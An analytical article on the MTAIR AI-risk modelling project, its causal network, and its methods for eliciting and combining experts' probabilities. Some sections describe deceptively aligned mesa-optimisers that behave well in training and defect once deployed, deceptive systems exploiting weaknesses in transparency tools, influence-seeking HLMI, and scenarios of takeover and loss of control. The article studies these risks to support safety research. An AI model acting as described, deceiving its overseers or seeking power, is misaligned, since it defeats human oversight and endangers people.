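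### From failed research to misaligned HLMI

The research modules lead to the node Misaligned HLMI, which is true if

(HLMI arises) AND (nobody aligns it ahead of time) AND (people can't correct course as they go).

A worldwide agreement never to build HLMI would make the first part false, but the team hadn't yet included that possibility.

The Incorrigibility module takes in the results of IDA research and the output of the learned-optimisation module. If HLMI is corrigible, whether by luck or because research succeeded, people can probably deal with dangerous behaviour as it appears. If it isn't, they have to notice the danger in time. This is harder if the system is deceptive or seeks influence, or if takeoff is fast.

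"Correct course as we go" can also succeed if AI systems close to HLMI advance safety research faster than they advance AI capabilities. The team thought this was more likely if the first such systems imitate or emulate humans, or if researchers have already reduced the remaining safety problems to ones that AI can work on.

The team's impression was that most people in AI safety believed developers have to align HLMI ahead of time, while some mainstream AI researchers preferred to correct course. The second position has since gained support inside Anthropic, a leading AI company. *Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 Anthropic essay about early AGI systems, argues that developers may be able to catch and fix misalignment even if they can't solve alignment. It compares the necessary safeguards to the bumpers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. In MTAIR, such safeguards would make an incorrigible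 system less dangerous by helping people notice and stop it.

For simplicity, the team included only two programmes in the "HLMI aligned ahead of time" module, HRAD and an attempt to fully describe human values for an AI to pursue. Neither relies on catching mistakes later, so takeoff speed matters less to them. The module omits IDA, although IDA's success requires a vetted procedure before HLMI arrives. As a result, successful IDA research in the model only improves people's chances of correcting HLMI, while successful HRAD research leads directly to HLMI that is aligned from the start. The team said that other programmes should fit into the module too, so this difference may be due more to the model being unfinished than to how IDA and HRAD differ.

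### Learned optimisation and deception

The learned-optimisation module covers a way HLMI could become incorrigible even if developers specify the right objective. Cottier based it mostly on *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which coined the term mesa-optimisation. Suppose developers want a program that finds the shortest way out of any maze, but every door in the training mazes is red, including the exit. The program may learn to search for red doors. In a maze with other red doors, it would search just as efficiently, but for a red door instead of the exit.

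*Modeling Risks From Learned Optimization* gives four conditions for a failure of inner alignment:

1. HLMI contains a mesa-optimiser.
2. The mesa-optimiser is pseudo-aligned, meaning that it behaves well in training but its goal doesn't hold up elsewhere.
3. This pseudo-alignment isn't safe enough to leave HLMI corrigible.
4. People fail to stop the unsafe system from being deployed.

Each condition assumes the ones before it, so the probability of failure is

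P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3).

With invented values of 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, the result is 0.10. Multiplying the values is valid even if the conditions are closely related, provided that whoever supplies each number assumes the earlier conditions hold. This assumption is easy to forget here because deception affects both of the last two conditions.

To explain deception, Cottier compared the system to three kinds of employee who all behave the same during a trial period. The first works hard because they like hard work. In the terms of Hubinger and colleagues, this employee has internalised the goal. The other two work hard because they have modelled what the company wants. One of them sincerely wants to be whatever the company considers a perfect employee and will accept correction, which corresponds to a corrigible mesa-optimiser. The other wants the salary and plans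 to slack off once the trial ends, which corresponds to a deceptive mesa-optimiser.

Deception makes a pseudo-aligned system more dangerous and also makes the danger harder to see. Suppose that such a system has a 40 per cent chance of being deceptive. If it is, the probability that it is unsafe is 0.9, and the probability that people fail to stop an unsafe system is 0.8. If it isn't, both probabilities are 0.3. The chance that the system is unsafe and people fail to stop it is then

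0.4 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.34.

An analyst who instead averages each probability over deceptive and honest systems gets 0.54 and 0.50, and the product of these averages is only 0.27. The model can avoid this error by using the same answer about deception for both conditions in each simulated run.

Whether a system that has modelled its training goal turns out to be deceptive depends on three comparisons with corrigible systems. The first is the number of possible systems of each kind. A deceptive system can have almost any final goal, because almost any would give it a reason to behave well until training ends, whereas a corrigible one has to point at the right goal. The second is how easily training produces each kind. A system can become deceptive only if it cares about what happens after the current round of training and understands that training might change it. The third is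 how likely each kind is to survive further training.

These comparisons may overlap, as the analogies do. If training is more likely to find deceptive systems only because there are more of them, an analyst who enters a high ratio both for how many there are and for how easy they are to find counts the same reason twice.

The model represents the effect of safety research with reduction factors. Researchers might make systems care less about the future, make their goals more robust, or develop transparency tools that reveal deception. The arrows from this research are causal, but the effect could be harmful. If a deceptive system exploited a weakness in the transparency tools, the tools could make people less likely to see the danger. Cottier allowed for this with a factor below 1, which in this model means the research increases the risk.

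People stop an unsafe system only if they know it is unsafe AND manage to coordinate, so they fail if they don't know OR don't coordinate. The two versions are logically equivalent, but the diagram uses the second because the module's output is a failure. If people have a 70 per cent chance of knowing, and a 60 per cent chance of coordinating if they know, they stop the system 42 per cent of the time and fail the other 58 per cent.

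### Catastrophe through a decisive advantage

A misaligned HLMI isn't yet a catastrophe in the model. The outcome depends on whether an AI project gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to overcome any opposition. A project could be a company team, a government laboratory or a military, and it includes both the HLMI and the people who direct it.

Governments, laws or rival AI systems may prevent this. If they don't, the first HLMI could pull ahead before it has competitors, one of many could outgrow the rest, or several could form a coalition. The model includes a simple economic calculation of how long a takeover might take. It assumes a project has taken over once it produces more than half of the world's output. Suppose a project starts with 1 per cent of that output and doubles its production every month, while everyone else's stays the same. It has to grow 99-fold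 to match the rest of the world, which takes about 6.6 months, so it would take over only if its lead were longer than that.

The team regarded half of world output as an upper bound on what a takeover requires. Historical analogies provide evidence about how much power is enough. Hitler gained power in Germany mostly by manipulating its politics, and Napoleon built up his Grande Armée during his conquest of Europe rather than before it. An HLMI that was good at manipulation might likewise need few resources at the start.

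The outcome called Catastrophically Misaligned HLMI is true if

(the lead project gains a decisive advantage) AND (that project is misaligned).

The project gains the advantage if it can and chooses to. It may choose to because its HLMI seeks influence, or because people on the project direct an HLMI aligned with them to take power. The project counts as misaligned if its HLMI is misaligned, or if the people are misaligned enough with the rest of humanity to cause an existential catastrophe themselves. The outcome therefore includes deliberate misuse, which Cottier and Shah left out of their map.

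The arrows into this outcome are true by definition. If both parts of the AND are true, the probability of the outcome is 1, and otherwise it is 0. No experiment could show that these arrows are wrong, because the team chose what the outcome means. No action can break the connection either, although people can prevent the outcome by preventing one of its parts.

But a definition can contain a factual assumption. The team assumed that a project will cause an existential catastrophe if it has a decisive advantage and interests that would lead it to cause one. It also assumed that a project will gain the advantage if it is able to and chooses to pursue it, which leaves out botched attempts. A user who disagrees with either assumption can't enter a probability for it, because the diagram uses an AND instead.

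### Loss of control without one

In all three named forms of Loss of Control, nobody gains a decisive advantage. The first two names come from Christiano's description of what failure could look like. The third comes from an essay that uses Moloch, a god who demands sacrifices, as a symbol of destructive competition.

| Outcome | What happens | Conditions besides nobody having a decisive advantage |
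|---|---|---|
| Slow-rolling Catastrophe | Many HLMI systems pursue imperfect stand-ins for what people want and send civilisation off course for good | HLMI is misaligned, society depends on AI, and the stand-ins differ enough from human wishes to threaten humanity's future |
| Correlated Automation Failure | Many HLMI systems seek influence and together take power from humans | HLMI is misaligned and seeks influence, and society depends on AI |
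| Extreme Moloch | People use HLMI to compete until they destroy most of what they value | Competition is extreme enough to destroy things of value |

The first two cases require society to depend on AI, because otherwise people could switch the systems off or recover after a collapse. Extreme Moloch requires neither dependence nor technical misalignment. Competition between owners could be ruinous even if every HLMI did exactly what its owner asked, so research that only aligns each system with its owner can't rule out this scenario.

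The condition that nobody has a decisive advantage separates the two main outcomes. Suppose that in 1,000 simulated runs, HLMI is misaligned and seeks influence, and society depends on AI. If the lead project can gain a decisive advantage in 300 of them, those runs end in Catastrophically Misaligned HLMI. The other 700 meet every condition in the table for Correlated Automation Failure. If those conditions are sufficient as well as necessary, all 1,000 runs end in catastrophe, and a policy that stopped any single project from gaining a decisive advantage would move 300 runs from one outcome to the other without reducing the number of catastrophes.

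That seems too strong, since dividing power among several projects could give people more time to respond. The team shared the general concern, saying that the logic separated outcomes more sharply and tied effects to causes more strictly than it thought justified. It also noted that researchers had little agreement about how to tell these kinds of failure apart.

Two omissions make the results harder to interpret. The model doesn't let people recover from a temporary loss of control. If people lost control in 200 of 1,000 runs but regained it in half of those, the chance of a permanent loss would be 10 per cent rather than 20. The model also leaves out worlds in which only some HLMI systems are aligned, so aligned systems can't help people contain the rest. Later work has treated loss of control less as a single event. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation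 Apollo Research, analysed degrees of it to help governments prepare, which would be hard with an outcome that is only true or false.

### From a theory of agents to a catastrophe

The instrumental convergence thesis is a theoretical claim that can affect one of these outcomes in the model, through its prediction that most capable agents would seek influence over people and resources.

| Node | Kind | Arrow to the next node |
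|---|---|---|
| The thesis is true | Claim | Evidence: it gives a reason to expect HLMI to seek influence. |
| HLMI seeks influence | State | A rule: the project then chooses to pursue a decisive advantage if it can get one. |
| The lead project chooses to pursue the advantage | State | Definition: the project gains the advantage if it can and chooses to. |
| The lead project gains the advantage | State | Definition: this is a catastrophe if the project is also misaligned. |
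| Catastrophically Misaligned HLMI | State | This is the final outcome. |

Another input to the influence-seeking node is whether HLMI meets the conditions of the thesis, for example by acting like an agent that pursues a goal. The arrow from this input is causal, because engineers could build a system that doesn't act like such an agent. A further input is an analogy with organisms, companies and states, which seek influence to varying degrees and so provide evidence about HLMI.

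A third input is deceptive alignment, and its arrow holds partly by definition. A deceptive system behaves well in training so that people will deploy it, which is already a way of influencing them. But it might stop seeking influence once deployed, so whether it goes on to seek power is an empirical question.

Suppose that the thesis has a probability of 0.7 and that HLMI has a 0.6 chance of meeting its conditions. HLMI seeks influence with a probability of 0.9 if both are true and 0.2 otherwise. The chance that it seeks influence is then

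0.42 × 0.9 + 0.58 × 0.2 = 0.49.

Suppose also that the lead project has a 30 per cent chance of being able to gain a decisive advantage, and that its HLMI has a 40 per cent chance of being misaligned. If these are independent of each other and of influence-seeking, the chance of catastrophe along this path is 0.49 × 0.3 × 0.4, or about 5.9 per cent.

If someone proved the thesis false, the chance that HLMI seeks influence would fall to 0.2 and the risk to 2.4 per cent. People can't make the thesis false, but engineers could also reduce the risk to 2.4 per cent by making sure that HLMI didn't meet the thesis's conditions.

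In the full model, influence-seeking makes dangerous behaviour harder to notice and correct, which makes misaligned HLMI more likely. It is also a condition for Correlated Automation Failure. A user who becomes more confident in the thesis will therefore raise the estimated risk in several places.

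## How the project planned to get its numbers

The MTAIR team planned to take most of its probabilities from experts, but it first wanted to know whether the experts would be answering the same questions. Where people agree on how the parts of a problem are related, an analyst can draw a network and let experts correct it. The analyst then asks each expert for a probability distribution at every node, averages the answers and runs the simulation. Manheim thought the future of AI was too disputed for this method, so the team designed its elicitation to explain the debates rather than settle them.

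### How far the work got

When Manheim published the plans in 2021, outsiders had influenced the model only through discussion and comments. Manheim, Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University and Julie Marble of APL had developed new elicitation methods and tested them inside the team, but had not yet used them with outside experts. Whether they would do so depended on the response to the plans. The team was also preparing a paper on where earlier elicitations had succeeded or failed.

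The project does not seem to have produced results from outside experts, either through the new methods or through questions about probabilities. The people involved continued with related work. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a thesis chapter about automating models like MTAIR, describes a 2022 study by Gruetzemacher on how to organise questions for forecasting tournaments. The study compared Bayesian networks with conditional trees, which show how the outcome of one event would change the probability of another. The trees are simpler but can represent fewer of the dependencies.

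Manheim now works at ALTER, an Israeli research organisation. In mid-2025, ALTER (2025) announced a project on technical AI futures and uncertainties for a small group of invited participants. A year later, ALTER (2026) reported that a separate project, which had taken up much of Manheim's time, had completed a Delphi study on standards for evaluating AI. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. ALTER did not present either project as a continuation of MTAIR.

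### Concepts before probabilities

The team put concepts first because experts disagree about what the model's terms mean. If one researcher counts any system that searches for solutions as a mesa-optimiser and another requires the system to have a stable goal of its own, they could agree completely about a future system and still give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 that it is a mesa-optimiser. Averaging these to 0.6 would combine answers to two different questions. Other experts may not know the terms. Only 21 per cent of the AI experts surveyed for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) had heard of instrumental convergence.

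To find such differences, the team adapted pile sorting, a method from sociology and anthropology. A session works as follows.

1. The interviewer gives the expert a set of cards with terms from AI and AI safety, and asks for a grouping that helps to explain what the terms are.
2. The expert moves the cards around while talking about the reasons and any doubts. They can add a card for a missing term, or copy a card that belongs in several groups.
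3. The interviewer asks what the terms mean, why certain cards belong together, how the groups are related and whether other people would agree.
4. The team keeps the final arrangement and its notes, then compares them with those from other experts.

Suppose one expert puts "mesa-optimiser" next to "deception", and another puts it next to "evolution" and "search". The first may think of mesa-optimisers mainly as a danger, and the second as a kind of algorithm that could be harmless. The interviewer can ask about this difference before anyone gives a probability.

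The team didn't know how to summarise the results without a long discussion of each session. A common way to analyse card sorts is to count how many people put each pair of cards together, but this works best with simple categories and a fixed set of cards. The count would wrongly show agreement if two experts both grouped "takeoff speed" with "corrigibility", one because a fast takeoff leaves little time for corrections and the other because both ideas seem confused.

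Even a perfect summary would not supply the network's arrows. An expert who puts two cards together sees a connection between them, but the pairing doesn't show which term bears on the other or how strongly. The team would still have had to ask about both.

### Choosing the experts

The right experts to ask depend on the question. Manheim expected people in AI safety to be most useful for clarifying the field's own concepts, while machine-learning researchers, cognitive scientists or evolutionary biologists might know more about particular claims. He wanted to put many questions to several groups, since each might think about the problem differently.

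This is hard when only one group knows the vocabulary. Manheim noted that people who aren't already concerned about mesa-optimisers probably can't give useful answers about them, which biases the results. Suppose 30 of 100 researchers know the concept and give it an average probability of 0.7, while the other 70 would average 0.3 if somebody explained it to them. Surveying only the 30 would give 0.7, but the average for all 100, once informed, would be 0.42. Explaining the term first would help, though the explanation could also bias the answers.

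Manheim also wanted to give more weight to leading experts, whose time is the hardest to get. But a researcher who proposes a good way to think about a problem isn't necessarily good at forecasting it, and generalist forecasters may do better. He hoped specialists would supply the concepts and forecasters would supply many of the numbers.

### Disagreements about structure and about numbers

Manheim distinguishes quantitative disagreements from fundamental ones, and the difference affects how an analyst can record them. Two people who disagree about how fast chips will improve can both enter a number in the same node, but someone who thinks AI will be aligned by default may reject the questions that follow from assuming otherwise.

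An expert's numerical answer can also reveal a gap in the model's structure. Manheim gave the example of an expert whose hardware forecast depends on whether AI speeds up economic growth before HLMI arrives. Suppose this expert expects compute per dollar to grow by 50 per cent a year if it does and by 20 per cent if it doesn't, and thinks the two cases equally likely. Recording only the average of 35 per cent would hide the dependence, so it is better to add an arrow from economic growth to hardware and record both numbers.

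Some disagreements remain even when people's numbers are close. Martin and colleagues describe an exercise in which superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) discussed AI risk with specialists. The two groups agreed on many quantitative predictions about AI but still disagreed about the risk. The forecasters seemed to have a more general distrust of arguments for catastrophe, which would not show up in any single estimate in a model.

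### Recording how sure an expert is

The team also wanted to know how confident experts were in their probabilities, and Manheim listed several ways to represent this. Suppose an expert thinks HLMI will probably contain a mesa-optimiser but has little evidence. The table uses invented numbers to show what the expert might enter under each approach.

| Approach | What the expert enters | How to read it |
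|---|---|---|
| Second-order probability | A distribution over probabilities, with a mean of 0.6 | The spread shows how unsure the expert is of the 0.6. |
| Imprecise probability | A range from 0.4 to 0.8 | No value in the range is the best estimate. |
| Dempster–Shafer theory | 0.4 for yes, 0.2 for no and 0.4 for "either" | The evidence supports yes to at least 0.4 and at most 0.8. |
| Subjective logic | The same three numbers and a base rate | The base rate decides how to divide the 0.4 for "either". |

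In subjective logic, these numbers give a probability of 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60 if the base rate is 0.5, and 0.44 if it is 0.1.

The approaches differ most when someone has to make a decision. A funder who will support research only if the probability is above 0.5 can't tell from a range of 0.4 to 0.8 whether to fund it. With a second-order distribution, the funder can use the mean. The spread is still useful because it suggests how much new evidence might change the expert's mind. The team leaned towards second-order distributions but hadn't made a final choice.

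Manheim's list of alternatives also included causal networks. These can show what an action would change, but drawing one doesn't show how confident an expert is in the numbers.

### A demonstration with someone else's numbers

Martin and colleagues' 2023 model shows how the software can handle experts' answers. It starts from Carlsmith's argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) about "APS" systems, meaning AI with advanced capabilities, the ability to plan, and strategic awareness. Carlsmith estimated the probabilities of six propositions about the period up to 2070, assuming for each that the earlier ones are true.

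| Proposition | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 0.65 |
| People have strong incentives to build them. | 0.80 |
| Systems that don't seek power in misaligned ways are much harder to build than superficially attractive ones that do. | 0.40 |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 0.65 |
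| This leads to the permanent disempowerment of almost all of humanity. | 0.40 |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | 0.95 |

Multiplying the six numbers gives about 5 per cent. A year later, Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10 per cent, according to the summary *Power seeking AI and existential risk*. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* lists a different set of six numbers that multiplies to 6.4 per cent, although it also gives the result as 5 per cent.

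The experts' answers in the demonstration came from reviews of a draft of Carlsmith's report, not from MTAIR's own survey. The funder Open Philanthropy had asked for the reviews, and many reviewers gave their own probabilities. The reviews first appeared in December 2021 in Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), with later additions, though Martin and colleagues date them to August 2022. The reviewers included several philosophers, an academic computer scientist and a software engineer on an AI research team. They answered Carlsmith's questions, so their numbers can't fill the nodes of the 2021 network.

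The result depends heavily on whose numbers the user selects. The article's example settings give a 0.37 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with Carlsmith's 5 per cent and the reviewers' median of 9.15 per cent. The model leaves some entries blank because a few reviewers were reluctant to accept the six-part division. Nate Soares of MIRI, for example, used three steps with probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which multiply to about 77 per cent. A table of six answers can't properly represent that disagreement, and a median that skips the blanks leaves out some of the reviewers who object to the structure.

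Even people who accept the six propositions can read them differently. At a workshop on the model, participants thought the third proposition was compatible with some developers building aligned APS systems while others built misaligned ones. Aligned systems could help prevent a takeover, so an expert who imagines them will give lower probabilities for the later steps. Participants also found that the $1 trillion threshold fitted poorly with a quiet takeover through manipulation and economic pressure. Card sorting was meant to reveal such differences before anyone entered a number.

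### What to fall back on when the model is doubtful

A user who trusts the model only partly needs a second estimate to combine with it. The demonstration gets this from the "outside view", which judges a case by comparing it with others instead of working through its details. The user enters a credence, a number from 0 to 1, for how strongly the outside view supports a catastrophe. The user's chosen weights then combine this with the result of the six propositions. The considerations behind the credence fall into five groups:

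- Humans displaced other species, and AI could displace humans in the same way.
- Many past arguments for an existential catastrophe proved wrong.
- It would be surprising if this century were the most important in history, though rapid economic growth is some evidence that it is.
- People have a poor record of forecasting the distant future.
- People often overestimate how much a new technology will change the world.

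In the model, these considerations are nodes without definitions, joined by dashed arrows. Martin and colleagues explain that the arrows should influence the user's thinking but do not affect the calculation. This is a clear way to show an argument beside a model without pretending to calculate the argument's strength, and the 2021 diagrams have nothing like it.

The credence itself is harder to interpret. A value of 0 means the considerations imply no risk, and 1 means they imply certain catastrophe. A poor record of forecasting implies neither, because it also casts doubt on forecasts that AI will be safe. Suppose the six propositions give a 10 per cent risk and two users both give them half the weight. One user treats the poor record as a reason to expect no catastrophe and enters 0, which gives a final estimate of 5 per cent. The other ignores detailed forecasts, relies on the comparison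 with displaced species and enters 0.4, which gives 25 per cent.

Doubt about an estimate is a reason to lower it only if the suspected errors mostly make it too high. Martin and colleagues discuss one such error, "sleepwalk bias", which is the tendency to underestimate how hard people will work to prevent a disaster. A warning often describes what will happen if nobody acts, and anyone who reads it as a prediction will overestimate the risk, so this bias is a reason to lower the estimate.

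The project also widened its use of the term "meta-uncertainty". In 2021, Manheim used it for general doubts about a model, which call for a fallback estimate. The 2023 article keeps that meaning but also applies the term to a probability distribution over experts' answers to a specific question, which requires a rule for combining answers that differ.

### Why averaging each node goes wrong

Averaging the experts' answers at each node can give a different result from averaging their conclusions, as it did for the two experts who answered 0.8 and 0.2. The gap widens as the experts disagree more. Suppose an optimist and a pessimist judge two conditions that they consider independent and that must both hold for a catastrophe to occur.

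| | First condition | Second condition | Both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Pessimist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.41 |

A network that holds only the average for each condition gives 0.25 instead of 0.41, because the averages don't reflect that anyone who gave a high answer to one question also gave a high answer to the other.

Martin and colleagues give the formula that explains the gap. If x and y are an expert's two answers and E stands for an average over experts,

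E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y).

The covariance, cov(x, y), measures how far the answers rise and fall together. Here it is 0.16, the difference between 0.41 and 0.25. The project's researchers say the covariances between experts' answers are probably not zero, but their model does not represent them.

The error grows with the number of steps. If the same two experts answered six such questions, the average of their final results would be about 27 per cent, while averaging each answer first would give 1.6 per cent. When only one condition has to hold, averaging first gives a result that is too high instead of too low. The experts' chances that at least one of two conditions holds are 99 and 19 per cent, which average 59 per cent, but averaging each answer first gives 75 per cent. MTAIR contains long chains of both kinds, so node-by-node averaging could make the results too low in some parts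 of the model and too high in others.

Combining the experts correctly also makes the two conditions dependent, even though each expert considers them independent. If the first condition turns out to be true, the pessimist looks more reliable and should get a weight of 0.9. The chance of the second condition then rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. The conditions are linked by how far to trust each expert, not by one causing the other, so the network needs a node for that trust.

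The demonstration avoids the problem when it calculates a separate result for each reviewer, but not when the user asks for the spread of opinion. The model then fits a distribution to the reviewers' answers to each question and draws from the six distributions independently. It can therefore create an imaginary expert who is as pessimistic as Soares about one step and very optimistic about the next. Half of the resulting risk estimates are below 1 per cent, although the reviewers' own median was 9.15 per cent.

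Part of that fall would happen even if the real answers were unrelated. Suppose two inputs are each equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, independently. Their product has a 25 per cent chance of being 0.01, a 50 per cent chance of being 0.09 and a 25 per cent chance of being 0.81. The mean is 0.25, the same as if both inputs were known to be 0.5, but the median is 0.09. Similarly, when Martin and colleagues made Carlsmith's six numbers increasingly uncertain, the median risk fell from 5 per cent to about 0.75 per cent while the mean barely changed.

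When a model lists steps that must all happen for a catastrophe, uncertainty about those steps can make the world look safer. If the model instead listed things that must all go right for humanity to survive, the same uncertainty would lower the median chance of survival and make the world look more dangerous. A decision based on the probability of catastrophe should use the mean, which doesn't depend on which way the modeller words the steps.

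The safest method is to run the whole network once for each expert and then combine the final results. An expert who rejects the structure can have a separate network, as long as its outcomes mean the same thing as those in the other networks. *Discussion*, another chapter of the thesis on automated models, similarly recommends using separate models for different assumptions when correlations are uncertain. Running the network for each expert takes more work than averaging, and it requires every expert to answer every question. If the biologists answer only the questions about brains and the engineers only those about chips, nobody has a complete set of answers, and the analyst has to judge how the missing ones would be related.

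### What each kind of node asks of an expert

A probability for a state node is a forecast, so analysts can eventually compare it with what happened. If a forecaster gives a 0.8 chance that a project will reach a certain amount of compute by 2030, the analyst can check in 2031. One common score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Here it would be 0.04 if the project succeeded and 0.64 if it failed. Over many questions, such scores show which forecasters deserve more weight.

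Scores help less with the states that matter most, because nobody can score a forecast of catastrophe in time to use the result. Analysts also cannot rely on scores from earlier questions to choose between superforecasters and AI specialists. Where the two groups make the same predictions about the next few years, they will get the same scores, however much they disagree about what comes later.

For a claim node, the number is the expert's confidence that a proposition is true, and it may never be possible to check whether it is. The interviewer can still ask what finding would change the expert's mind. If two experts name different findings, they are probably assessing different claims, and the analyst shouldn't average their answers. Carlsmith's sixth proposition depends partly on values, so people could agree about everything that happens after AI takes control and still disagree about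 whether humanity has lost its potential.

Weighting nodes are the easiest to misunderstand. An expert who answers 0.3 when asked how reliable long-term forecasting is might mean that three in ten such forecasts come true, or that a decision-maker should give the model 30 per cent of the weight. The second meaning is advice about how to use the model, so no event could make it correct.

It may be better to ask users for the probability of the outcome twice, before and after they see the model's estimate. Suppose a user first puts the risk of catastrophe at 2 per cent, learns that the model gives 10 per cent, and then settles on 4 per cent. The user has moved a quarter of the way to the model's estimate, which implies a weight of 0.25 for the model and 0.75 for the earlier belief. A reliability score alone leaves out that earlier belief, which is what the user falls back on if the model is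 unreliable.

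## Which questions the mixed model can and cannot answer

An analyst might use a network like MTAIR to find out why two people disagree, work out what a piece of news implies, see which inputs matter most, decide what is worth researching, or predict what a policy would do. Interpreting news requires only a coherent set of beliefs, but predicting a policy's effect also requires getting the causes right. A network that answers one of these two questions well can give the opposite of the correct answer to the other.

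An invented example shows how. Suppose that aligning HLMI is either easy or hard, with equal probability, and that nobody can change which it is. Funders have some idea of the difficulty, so they invest heavily in alignment research in 80 per cent of the worlds where alignment is hard and in 20 per cent of those where it is easy. A thousand simulated histories would then look like this.

| Alignment | Investment | Histories | Chance of success | Successes |
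|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | High | 100 | 0.9 | 90 |
| Easy | Low | 400 | 0.8 | 320 |
| Hard | High | 400 | 0.4 | 160 |
| Hard | Low | 100 | 0.2 | 20 |

More investment helps whether alignment is easy or hard. Yet only 250 of the 500 histories with high investment (50 per cent) end in success, compared with 340 of the 500 with low investment (68 per cent). Someone who hears that funders have invested heavily should become more pessimistic, because heavy investment is evidence that alignment is hard.

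But a funder who decides to invest heavily doesn't make alignment any harder. The probability that it is hard stays at 0.5, so

P(success | do(high)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65

P(success | do(low)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50.

Seeing high rather than low investment lowers the predicted chance of success by 18 points, while choosing high investment raises it by 15. The sign reverses because the funders know something about how hard alignment is and tend to invest more when it is hard. If they had decided by coin toss, the success rate in the histories would be 65 per cent with high investment and 50 per cent with low, which matches the 15-point effect of choosing. If they had known the difficulty for certain and invested heavily only when alignment was hard, the rates would be 40 per cent with high investment and 80 per cent with low, so high investment would look most harmful when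 the funders were best informed.

### Locating a disagreement

Suppose a funder will pay for heavy investment only if it raises the probability of success by more than 15 percentage points. Two advisers accept the chances of success in the table, but the optimist gives easy alignment a probability of 0.9 and the pessimist gives it 0.1. Heavy investment gains 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.11, or 11 points, under the optimist's probabilities and 19 points under the pessimist's. The optimist therefore advises against the investment and the pessimist advises for it, and their crux is the difficulty of alignment.

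Suppose the optimistic adviser also thinks other funders are well informed, while the pessimistic adviser thinks they choose at random. This dispute affects what each adviser would conclude from the news of a large grant, but not whether their own client should invest. A disagreement can therefore be a crux for one question and irrelevant to another. An analyst can find the cruxes for a given question by copying one adviser's numbers into the other's model, one node at a time, and seeing which change reverses the answer.

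To show which assumption causes a disagreement, the network needs a separate node for each disputed assumption, and the people who disagree have to interpret each node the same way and supply numbers for it. Every arrow can be evidential if they disagree only about what to believe, but if they disagree about what to do, the model also has to calculate the effects of actions correctly. Otherwise, it may identify the wrong assumption as the source of the disagreement.

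MTAIR is best suited to finding where people disagree. Its module on analogies, for example, separates doubts about what happened in human evolution from doubts about whether evolution is relevant to AI. The map is weakest on debates the team couldn't fit into it, such as those about highly reliable agent designs and most of transparency research. The project also didn't collect numerical estimates from experts, so readers have to compare experts' views themselves.

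Manheim's aims for the project were modest enough to be achievable despite these gaps. He wanted the model to inform decisions or, failing that, to clarify why people dispute them, and he accepted that the conceptual model might prove more valuable than the estimates. The example supports this view, because a diagram with arrows from difficulty to both investment and success would show readers, before anyone had estimated anything, that they shouldn't judge alignment research by comparing well-funded worlds with poorly funded ones.

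### Updating on news

To interpret news, an analyst needs the probability of each combination of the variables' values. These probabilities must reflect every way the news bears on the outcome, but the direction of causation doesn't matter. MTAIR's team drew its arrows with this use in mind, so one might expect the network to be reliable for it.

One obstacle is that the software calculates only forwards. An analyst can work around this by keeping the simulated histories that match the new information and discarding the rest. Alignment is hard in 400 of the 500 histories with high investment, so the probability that it is hard rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The method works badly for rare events. If a catastrophe occurs in 10 of 1,000 histories, an analyst has only ten cases in which to study which assumptions lead to it.

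A missing arrow is a more serious problem. In the module on Iterated Distillation and Amplification, the team described no arrow from the difficulty of the problem to investment. Without that arrow, our example would put the chance of success at 65 per cent for a user who had only read that investment was heavy, when the right answer is 50. If a "fire alarm" brought in money, the sudden rise in funding would be evidence that little time is left, but a user who entered a higher value for investment would only see the research finish sooner.

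This part of MTAIR therefore treats the investment as if the user had made it happen. The arrow from HLMI's arrival date to the number of remaining breakthroughs has the opposite problem, because it suits only a user who has learned the date. Both parts use the same kind of arrow, so a user who enters a value cannot tell whether the model treats it as something they learned or something they caused.

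### Testing sensitivity

A sensitivity test needs a working calculation and a plausible range for each input. MTAIR had the software and part of the calculation, but few of the ranges.

Analytica can automatically rank a model's uncertain inputs by importance. According to Analytica's *Importance analysis*, the program calculates the rank correlation between each input's samples and the output's, ignoring the sign. A rank correlation ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how consistently one quantity rises or falls with another. Usually a few inputs account for most of the uncertainty in the output, so modellers can use the ranking to decide which estimates to improve first.

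That is a sensible way to spend a modeller's time, but the ranking is of little use for choosing policy. If we count success as 1 and failure as 0 in our thousand histories, the correlation with success is 0.47 for easy alignment and −0.18 for high investment. The program would drop the minus sign and report the second figure as 0.18. If the funders had tossed coins, that correlation would have been +0.15, with investment raising the chance of success. A reader who saw only 0.18 and 0.15 could not tell that the two correlations have opposite signs.

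A high rank also doesn't mean that anyone can influence the input. The next table shows the effect of changing one node of each kind, starting from the model's overall 59 per cent chance of success. For the weighting node, it assumes that a user who half trusts the model falls back on an estimate of 19 per cent.

| Node | Kind | Change | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | Claim | From known to be false to known to be true | 36% → 82% |
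| Trust in the model | Weighting | From full to half | 59% → 39% |
| Investment | State | From known to be low to known to be high | 68% → 50% |

The claim moves the result by 46 points, the weight by 20 and investment by 18. A funder can choose only investment, which has the smallest effect, and that effect has the wrong sign. The claim's effect shows how much the forecast depends on something nobody can control. The weight's effect reflects only the gap between the model and the user's fallback estimate.

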